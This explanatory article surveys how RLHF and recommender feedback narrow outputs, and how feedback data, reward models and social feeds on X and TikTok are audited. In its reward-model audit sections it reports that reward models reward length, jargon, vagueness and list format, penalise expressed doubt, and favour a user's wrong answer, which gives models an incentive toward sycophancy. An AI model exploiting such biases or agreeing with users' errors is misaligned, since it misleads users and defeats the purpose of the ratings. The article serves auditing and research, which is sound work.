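Tuning would concentrate a model's answers even if the ratings had no such bias. By the first section's formula, it multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* how strongly a small difference in scores can change these odds. When two answers' scores differ by 0.1, raters prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, that answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Better ratings or more computing power would not help, because the narrow distribution is the correct solution to the problem the developers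 set.

A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference, but this favours answers that were common before tuning. In one example, a common answer scores 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer scores 1. The two are equally likely after tuning only when β is roughly 0.13. The common answer remains more likely at higher values, while at lower values the higher-scoring answer overtakes it, and the common one almost disappears as β shrinks further.

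Answers with exactly equal scores keep their old odds relative to each other. This often applies to maths, where training typically gives 1 to any correct solution and 0 to the rest, so an unusual correct method remains as rare, relative to the usual one, as it was before. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference model only counteracts this. Without the penalty, a model that always gives one correct answer gets as much reward as a model that alternates between two, so the objective gives no incentive to keep the second. The answer that comes up more often during training also gets reinforced more often.

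The Olmo results only partly fit this. The last stage of training for Think and Instruct had no such penalty. It made Instruct's maths answers much less varied, but made Think's answers slightly more varied overall.

The highest-scoring kind of answer need not be the one people like best. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that generate pictures from a description. After preference tuning, the pictures had similar faces, layouts and lighting regardless of the description. The reward model was biased toward smooth, glossy images, and tuning concentrated the output on that style. In one case where the description called for minimalism, the reward model gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture that a person marked down.

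### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. If half the raters strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference. If the split is 55 to 45, tuning at β = 0.05 can take a model that gives each answer half the time and make it give the majority's choice 98% of the time, so 45% of people would almost never get the answer they prefer.

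With more than two answers, the majority's preference can lose as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), cited in Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a *Borda count*, which ranks answers by their total wins. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with C, while A beats C only 55% of the time. Which preference is lost can therefore depend on which other answers were compared.

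There is good evidence that people disagree in this way and that reward models handle the disagreement badly. Crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about the same answers in the MultiPref data described in the first section. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements for each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where individual preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

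It is harder to say whose views disappear. Karouzos and colleagues used PRISM to test for a range of perspectives on contested topics, and found that the Think model's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another fairly often, so it may have kept more than one position while its phrasing converged, or it may have been inconsistent. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Skobelev and colleagues, show that language models standing in for survey respondents misrepresent identity groups and understate the variety within them. Both findings concern the overall result of training, so neither isolates the effect of averaging over raters.

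### Losing the ability to switch

A one-sided default would matter less if users could get another point of view by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they still can after post-training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each difference, they trained two copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one towards each side.

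Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the side they were trained on for nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they chose that side more often even when the instructions described the opposite view and told them to follow it. Reinforcement learning and DPO had the same effect, which was stronger when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker.

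The models mostly failed to recognise the other view rather than refusing to express it. When asked which option matched a given view, they answered incorrectly on most of the questions where they had also failed to follow instructions. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened that ability too.

The fully trained Llama models probably still retained knowledge of the opposing view in some form. After Dierking and colleagues gave them a little practice at matching options to views, their success at both recognising and following the opposing view rose from near zero to over 90%, while their defaults barely changed. A company can therefore choose a default without necessarily giving up the alternatives, but it has to test both. The experiment used a far more one-sided signal than real tuning does, so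 it shows what can happen but doesn't measure how much commercial chatbots have lost.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Supervised fine-tuning reduced Olmo's diversity more than any other stage, but it can also increase diversity. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on real people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question matched, then divided that by the rate for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more alike than people's. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning with enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1.

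They repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. This time the models' ratios started both above and below 1, ranging from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its data, as training does with recommenders. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates of coincidence is at most the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1.

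This is compatible with the Olmo results because the data were so different. The survey data came from many people, while Olmo's Think model learned from two other models. Each model's diversity moved towards that of its data, which was low for Olmo. The guarantee does not extend to preference tuning. Skobelev and colleagues note that the causes of narrowing there persist however much preference data a company collects.

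### When uniformity helps

If a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time. The base Olmo model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt and the Think model solved 93%, so much of the diversity lost there consisted of mistakes. The Think model also lost 79% of its diversity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, where a model's answers should agree on the truth.

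Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers, to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, which means the model was satisfying the instructions in fewer ways.

Uniform answers can hurt performance even when only one answer is right. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequent pattern in reinforcement learning on checkable problems: training improves a model's results with one attempt per problem but worsens them with many. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second does better with one try. With eight tries, the first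 solves over 99% of the problems, while the second still solves 70%. This difference matters to anyone who can easily check several answers and keep one that works.

The loss of variety is clearer in stories, ideas and advice on contested questions, though individual users may not notice it. An AI judge preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 tuned stories on the same prompt had only as much variety as about 2.6 completely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Tuning therefore helps someone who wants one story, but not a magazine that receives a thousand of them.

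Skobelev and colleagues cite two experiments with human writers that found a similar effect. In Doshi and Hauser (2024), help from AI could improve the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In Anderson and colleagues (2024), people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people using another creativity tool, but the ideas differed less from person to person.

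### Training on selected answers

Many tuning methods now train a model on its own answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how companies and researchers build tuning data, describes a cycle in which the model writes several answers, a person or an AI judge selects among them, and the selections become the next round's training data. This feedback loop resembles the one in recommenders, with the model's answers in place of the items shown to users.

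A simple case shows how it can narrow a model even if every round of training reproduces its data perfectly. Suppose a model writes in a plain style half the time and an ornate style half the time. It writes two answers to each prompt, a person keeps one, and the next model trains on the answers people kept. When the two styles compete, people keep the plain one 60% of the time. If the plain style's share is $p$, its share in the next round is

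$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6$$

The first term covers prompts where both answers are plain, and the second covers prompts where the styles differ.

| Rounds of selection | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plain answers | 50% | 55% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

People prefer the plain style 60 to 40 throughout, but after four rounds the model's output is already more one-sided than their preference. The ornate style eventually becomes so rare that people seldom get the chance to pick it. If a fifth of each round's data came from the original, evenly mixed text, the plain share would level off at about 68%.

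Repeated preference tuning compounds in the same way. If each tuned model becomes the reference model for the next round and the scores stay the same, the formula after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds of mild tuning at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round of strong tuning at β = 0.1. A company that compared each model only with the previous one would see ten small changes and could miss how large the total change was.

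Rare answers can disappear even if the people choosing between answers have no preference. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. When it is absent, a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from. Skobelev and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that repeated training on generated data removed the unusual cases first.

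Song reports that AI judges tend to favour text from their own model family, which adds a further bias. If the judge and the model being tuned come from the same family, each round of tuning selects for the style they already share. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different developers may also resemble one another partly because they trained on one another's output, but the developers don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

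## How are feedback data and reward models audited before they are used?

A company can look for many of these faults before training on the feedback. A *feedback audit* examines feedback data, or a reward model trained on it, for errors, gaps and unwanted preferences. Every audit needs something to compare the feedback with. For a recommender's log, the best comparison is people's reactions to items shown to them at random. For ratings of chatbot answers, the comparison is usually a second set of human judgements, which can have the same faults as the first.

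### Logs and random exposure

Yahoo! R3 is the data set from the radio study in the first section, which compared volunteered ratings with ratings of random songs. The comparison would fail if people rated songs differently in a survey than in ordinary use. Marlin and colleagues checked about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the ratings agreed well. Using 400 of the listeners, they then estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of having a volunteered rating if the listener would give it five stars, and a 1.4% chance if the listener would give it one. Some of that gap comes from exposure, because listeners' ratings influenced what their stations played.

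Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, ran a much larger test on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Each time the recommender drew up a list for one of the selected users, there was a fixed probability that the app would replace a randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. In just over two weeks in 2022, 27,285 users received 1,186,059 of these random videos without knowing it. The data set records 12 kinds of reaction, including likes and viewing time. It leaves out light users, because the researchers dropped anyone who received fewer than ten random videos, and the pool is tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the users' full logs.

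Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used this data to audit a common business report, the average reaction to each category of video. Their procedure would suit any service that has some random exposure:

1. Take both logs from the same dates and the same part of the app.
2. Keep only the users and videos that appear in both logs, and record how many this removes.
3. Calculate the average reaction to each category in each log.
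4. Compare the overall level and the order of the categories separately.

The remaining data covered 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video that the recommender had chosen for them and 13.3% of one inserted at random. The order of the categories changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories the same. About 73% of the gap arose within individual videos, meaning that people watched more of the same video when the recommender had chosen it for them. This is largely what a recommender is meant to achieve, but using the ordinary log to estimate how much people in general like these videos would give a figure two and a half times too high.

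The second step also checks coverage. The selected users saw 7,274 different videos at random but only 5,494 through ordinary recommendations, so the ordinary log had no feedback from them on about a quarter of the videos. Coverage of users was worse, because the audit excluded anyone who had seen fewer than five categories in the ordinary log, which was about half of them. An auditor should also count the feedback for each combination of item type and user group, because a log with plenty of comedy and plenty of older users may still have almost no feedback from older users on comedy.

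The viewing figures suggest that showing random items loses a service some goodwill. *ACT* (2025) describes a way to lose less, in which a live recommender shows pairs of random items on a small fraction of requests. The pairs come from items the system has already shortlisted, so items that never reach the shortlist still get no feedback.

### Why accuracy tests on logs reward popularity

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the logged clicks and counting how many the model predicts. Suppose a service has 1,000 users and two songs, a hit that 400 users like and a niche song that the other 600 like. The service has shown the hit to everyone and the niche song to only 100 users, picked at random. If users click on whatever they like, the log holds 400 clicks on the hit and about 60 on the niche song.

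One model recommends the hit song to everybody. Another predicts which song suits each person and is right for 80% of each group.

| | Always the hit | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Logged clicks predicted | 400 of 460 (87%) | 368 of 460 (80%) |
| Users given the song that suits them | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The test on the log ranks the worse model higher because it leaves out the 540 fans of the niche song who were never shown it. The service can correct the ranking by showing each user one of the two songs at random and, for each model, counting only the cases where the song shown is the one that model would have picked. Each model has about 500 such cases, and users click in about 200 of them for the worse model and 400 for the better one.

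Marlin and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. When they let a standard model divide listeners into more taste groups, it fitted the volunteered ratings more closely, but its error on the random songs rose slightly. Its lowest average error on those songs was 1.21 stars. A version that accounted for how likely listeners were to volunteer each rating had an error of 0.71.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared 97 model configurations on MovieLens. They ranked the models by ordinary tests on logged data and by how well the models found films that 51 users had said they were very interested in watching. For lists of ten films, the best of the log tests had a Kendall's tau of 0.29 with the users' judgements, which means the two methods ordered a pair of models the same way about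 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two of the models that did best on the users' judgements came 40th and 38th in one of the log tests. The study also tried different ways of choosing the test films, and no single design was always best. The users' judgements are an imperfect standard too, since the 51 people judged films that a set of algorithms had recommended, not a random sample.

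A service that never shows items at random can still look for warning signs of bias. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) ranks recommenders by their test scores and again by the average popularity of what they recommend. If the two rankings are similar, the test may be rewarding popularity. The study then fills in missing judgements with a language model's guesses and treats a weaker correlation between the rankings as a sign of less bias. I would be cautious about that inference, because random guesses would also weaken the correlation.

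Popular items would keep some advantage even if the data were complete. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that when accuracy is averaged over all users, a model can score well by serving the majority, even if it serves people with unusual tastes badly.

### What do preference data reward?

The simplest way to check comparisons of chatbot answers is to give the same pairs to several people and see whether they agree more often than they would by chance. Three people who pick at random between two answers are unanimous a quarter of the time, so 30% unanimity is only slightly better than chance. Low agreement may come from careless work, answers of similar quality or real differences in taste. Showing raters the same pair again some weeks later helps to separate these causes, since someone with a settled preference should make the same choice again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)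 recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits because raters' labels can drift over time.

Agreement figures don't show what the raters were rewarding. An auditor can test for suspected traits, such as length, but will miss any that nobody thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had a language model propose the traits:

1. The model reads a pair of answers and the rater's choice, and suggests rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
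2. Software groups the rules that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining rule to every pair, choosing the first answer, the second or neither.
4. The auditor keeps the rules that match the raters' choices more often than they contradict them.

A rule of choosing the overly long answer matched 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested topics. A rule of choosing the numbered list matched 62% and 72%, respectively. Other preferences differed between the collections. A rule of favoring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

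In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify the traits that distinguish paired answers numerically before describing them in words. A language model turns each answer into a vector, and the auditor subtracts one vector in the pair from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. For each feature, a language model reads the pairs where it is strongest and describes what they have in common, and a second model checks that description against pairs the first has not seen. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held fixed.

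| Collection | Trait | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

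The steps before the regression use only the answers, so a company can do them before paying any raters. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, collecting more ratings won't show whether people like formality.

The refusal preference affected reward model training. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data picked the safe answer in 46% of safety tests, compared with 9% for one trained on the original data and 25% for random guessing. Findeis and colleagues' method had missed this preference.

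Neither method can establish why people chose as they did. The result for sustainability may not reflect hostility to environmental concerns, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the conversations, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to them. A reward model could still learn to mark sustainability down where it is relevant. The features Movva and colleagues identified account for only about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so much of what such a model can learn from the data remains unidentified.

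An average over all raters can hide opposite preferences. Most raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of PRISM raters born in different regions and found that one favoured concise answers while the other often wanted more detail. Their analysis used only 30 and 80 comparisons and no separate test data, so the result needs more testing before it can support a conclusion about the regions.

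The preference for agreeable answers also varied with how much was at stake for the user. It was similar on average in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found opposite patterns when they split the comparisons by stakes. From low to high stakes, the preference rose from 7.8 points to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

### Changing one trait at a time

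A reward model will score any text an auditor gives it, which makes controlled experiments possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests five traits in this way:

1. Collect about 100 questions and have a language model answer them.
2. Have the model rewrite each answer to add one trait, for example by making it longer, while changing nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to take the trait out again. Both versions have now been through a rewrite, so any habits that rewriting adds should cancel out.
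4. Score both versions with the reward model, and ask three people which they prefer.
5. Calculate the *skew*, which is the share of pairs where the reward model prefers the version with the trait, and the *miscalibration*, which is the share where its choice conflicts with the human majority.

The table gives averages for four reward models.

| Added trait | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it (skew) | Conflict with majority (miscalibration) | Agreement among raters |
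|---|---|---|---|---|
| List format | about 90% | 90% | 13% | 81% |
| Length | 34% | 60% | under 44% | 72% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | over 50% | 77% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | 61% | over 50% | 86% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | about 50% | 41% | 74% |

Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The sycophancy row shows why an audit needs both measures. People and reward models chose the flattering version about equally often, but in many cases for different questions.

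Some of the conflict comes from the raters. The agreement figures count a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%. The raters did no better than that on length or sycophancy. Their general lean towards shorter answers is still informative, but on any one pair, three different people could easily have produced the opposite majority, and no reward model could have predicted which way the vote would go. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the raters there were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

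The training data partly explain the reward models' preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the models, people chose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two contained any. Yet when nothing else differed, people rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five. Presumably the answers with jargon in the training data tended to be better in other ways, and the models learned to score jargon itself more highly. Their skew of 48% is no higher than the 54% in the training data, so they seem to have reproduced a misleading correlation without amplifying it.

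### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the standard was correctness rather than a majority vote.

One test for length bias compared a wrong answer to a maths problem with two correct ones, a normal version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The oldest model barely distinguished right from wrong at normal length, but it often scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The new bias is not general,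 since the leading model's scores still rose with length on a broad set of questions (a correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the longer answers were better.

All five models penalized expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and they preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite preference in a collection of answers about images rated by an AI model. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected answers of similar length. A company that corrected for a dislike of hedging without checking its own data could strengthen an existing preference for hedging.

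To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions each model got right without a user's suggestion, then added a wrong one. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. The audit also found that scores depended on where an answer appeared in a list of options and were weakly correlated with how closely the text resembled the style of particular language models.

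Biases related to length, hesitation and position were fairly easy to reduce by removing a single pattern from the reward model's internal activity. Bias toward agreement was harder to reduce, because the same treatment made the models less willing to side with users who were right.

### The limits of an audit

An audit is only as reliable as the standard it uses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models and people both chose list format about 90% of the time, so the test showed little conflict over that trait. If people pick lists because they look organised, whether or not they explain anything better, the audit counts a shared bias as a success. Known correct answers avoid this problem, but they don't exist for personal advice, stories or most political questions. In those cases, somebody has to decide what people ought to prefer. Movva and colleagues call the votes against refusals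 in Chatbot Arena misaligned, and many of the winning answers were unsafe. But the voters were expressing what they wanted, and a company could reasonably accept some of those preferences, such as the one for romantic role play among adults, while rejecting others.

Strong preference tuning can also turn a small bias in a reward model into a large one, as earlier sections showed. Skew and miscalibration give little warning of this because they measure how often a model prefers an answer, not how strongly. The reward-gap test in the section on rater bias measures the strength of the preference.

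Some behaviors also become more common without being rewarded, as emoji use did in one of Meta's chatbots, and only testing the finished system can detect them.

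## How are finished systems tested for narrowing and for harm caused by feedback?

Testing a finished recommender is difficult because people help shape their own feeds. If someone's feed fills with angry posts, the algorithm may have promoted them, or the person may follow angry people. The usual tests separate these causes in different ways, but none does so completely.

### Separating the algorithm from its users

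*Test accounts*, or sock puppets, are accounts researchers create and control. If two accounts behave identically but get different feeds, the platform must have caused the difference. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with test accounts. TikTok suits this method because its "For You" feed consists almost entirely of algorithmic recommendations, so users' own choices explain less of what appears. But a test account shows how a platform responds to one pattern of behaviour, which may differ from how real people behave.

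*Donated data* comes from people who let researchers copy their viewing history or record their feeds with a browser extension. The behaviour is real, but researchers don't control it. Someone who clicks on many angry posts may have chosen them freely or because earlier recommendations offered little else. Comparing two feeds within one account removes some of this uncertainty, since the same person uses both.

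Experiments on real users give the clearest evidence of how a feed affects people. Researchers can run them without the platform's help by using a browser extension that rearranges a feed before it appears on screen. In a study that The Decoder describes, a language model flagged posts on X that attacked political opponents or supported political violence. The extension removed these posts for one randomly assigned group and promoted them for another. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used the same approach on X, Facebook and Reddit, and one of its ranking algorithms acted on the most political fifth of the posts each time a feed loaded. Because users are assigned at random, any later difference between the groups comes from the changed feeds. These experiments don't show why the platform had ranked the posts as it did.

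X also lets users switch between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run two experiments at once, turning the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the algorithmic one. Nearly 5,000 users took part, according to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), and turning the algorithm on made political opinions more conservative.

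A company can also run a closed-loop simulation before release, with invented users whose choices feed back into training. The tester controls everything in the simulation, so they can change one part of the algorithm and attribute the result to that change. The results depend on how the tester assumes users behave, as explained in the section on retraining.

### Two audits of X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make test accounts behave less mechanically. They wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and created 80 X accounts for each. Acting as the account's persona, the language model GPT-4o read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts browsed for 24 days, starting on 5 November 2024, the day of the US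 election, and split their time between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

For each type of post, the table gives the percentage change from its share of the "Following" feed to its share of the "For You" feed.

| Type of post | Share of "Following" | Change, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% |
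| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −1% | −17% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3% | −11% | +38% |

Toxic posts therefore made up about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 3.9% of the chronological one. Right-leaning posts increased about equally for both groups, which is hard to explain as personalisation. The changes of −6%, −4%, −1% and +3% are too close to zero to count as effects.

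Morosini and colleagues call these changes amplification, meaning amplification relative to the chronological feed. Their comparison doesn't show whether X's output was more skewed than the feedback X trained on, and testing that would require X's logs. The chronological feed also isn't a neutral baseline, because each account chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. The "For You" feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the two feeds differ in their pool of posts as well as in their order.

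An earlier audit of the same platform, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, also found more hostile content under engagement ranking than in a chronological feed. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the reason. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The participants filled in a questionnaire that scored them on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds. The researchers then scored the posts on the same values.

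Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to clash with those values. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) attributes much of this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but also replied to posts that angered them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from other interactions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, saying that people tend to engage more with content they disagree with, but Epstein's comments to 404 Media limit the mismatch to replies.

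The study was observational, so it can't alone establish that replying changed anyone's feed. People may also reply angrily more often because their feeds already contain more to be angry about. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, publicly confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, and that angry replies had brought people more of the same content. Bier said X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, which cut such content by an order of magnitude. Both audits used data from autumn 2024, so neither can confirm the later change or its effect.

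Morosini and colleagues' accounts never replied to anything, but the left-leaning ones still got far more toxic posts, so replying can't be the only way to end up with such a feed. X's model may have learned from millions of real users which posts left-leaning people reply to, and then shown those posts to any account that resembled theirs.

### Following a fault from one stage to the next

Outside audits see only the final feed. Developers can open up the system and check each part, which matters more now that some recommenders use language models to prepare their data. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, tested three published systems in this way. One uses a language model to invent interactions for items that have no feedback yet. Another has it write profiles of users and items, and the third has it recommend titles directly. The test has three phases:

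1. Compare what the language model generates with the real data, and run it twice to see whether it gives the same answer.
2. Measure the *popularity gap*, which is the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items people went on to choose, and count recommendations of items that don't exist.
3. Add the recommendations to the training data as if users had accepted them, retrain, and repeat for five periods.

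In the first phase, the model invented many signals. The occupations it inferred from people's film histories in MovieLens were wrong 93% of the time. It often chose "film critic", which isn't among the occupations in the data. The high error rate is not very surprising, because a list of films reveals little about someone's job. The fault is that the system still used the guesses. For gender the error rate was 25%, but about 28% of MovieLens users are women, so guessing "male" every time would have done almost as well. The profiles labelled about 86% of users as male, which amplified the imbalance in the data. When the researchers ran the model again on the same histories, it changed its estimate of age for 21% of users.

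In the second phase, the two systems that used generated data favoured popular items more than users' real choices did, on all three data sets. The system that recommended titles directly had about the same popularity bias as the real choices, or slightly less, but 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the local businesses it recommended did not exist. Park and colleagues suggest that these invented items may have made its lists look more diverse. A test of popularity bias alone would have ranked this system best despite the invented items.

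Most of these problems persisted through the third phase, and the popularity gap kept growing. Park and colleagues also found that users separated into two groups in the third system's internal vectors, with the distance between the groups' centres rising from 3.7 to 9.3. The groups didn't differ in the genres they watched or in how popular their recommendations were. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed little or no such separation. Retraining can lengthen vectors without changing users' relative positions, so I would want to see the distance divided by the typical vector length before reading much into it.

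They attribute this to the model coming to rely on its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item that got most of the model's attention was one the system had recommended rather than one the user had chosen. But users in this stress test accepted every recommendation, so their recent histories contained little else. When half of the new items were real choices, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, which is close to what we'd expect from a model that gave most weight to recent items regardless of their source. The real choices also improved accuracy. The share of users' later choices that the system found rose by 24% over the five periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% when users accepted everything.

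### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some testing compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- *Transparency.* A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations in its terms and conditions (Article 27). It must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38).
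- *Risk assessment.* At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, it must assess how its design, including its recommenders, contributes to risks such as harm to children, public health or elections (Article 34). It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35).
- *Independent audit.* Every year, it must pay an outside auditor to check its compliance (Article 37).
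- *Data access.* It must give approved researchers the data they need to study these risks, and let qualifying researchers use data that is already public (Article 40).

The Act requires a company to look for particular harms. Narrowing matters legally when it contributes to one of them, but the Act sets no limit on narrowing or popularity bias as such.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, brought such a case against TikTok on 6 November 2026. Its preliminary finding was that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its feed, in which watching videos on a subject brings more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the findings rest on Articles 34 and 35 and have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily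 finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image among the subjects where endless repetition can do harm.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials describe how they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so the alleged harm came from the sequence rather than any single video. They found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

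Officials sensibly kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them, but this prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can still examine the evidence and challenge it. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

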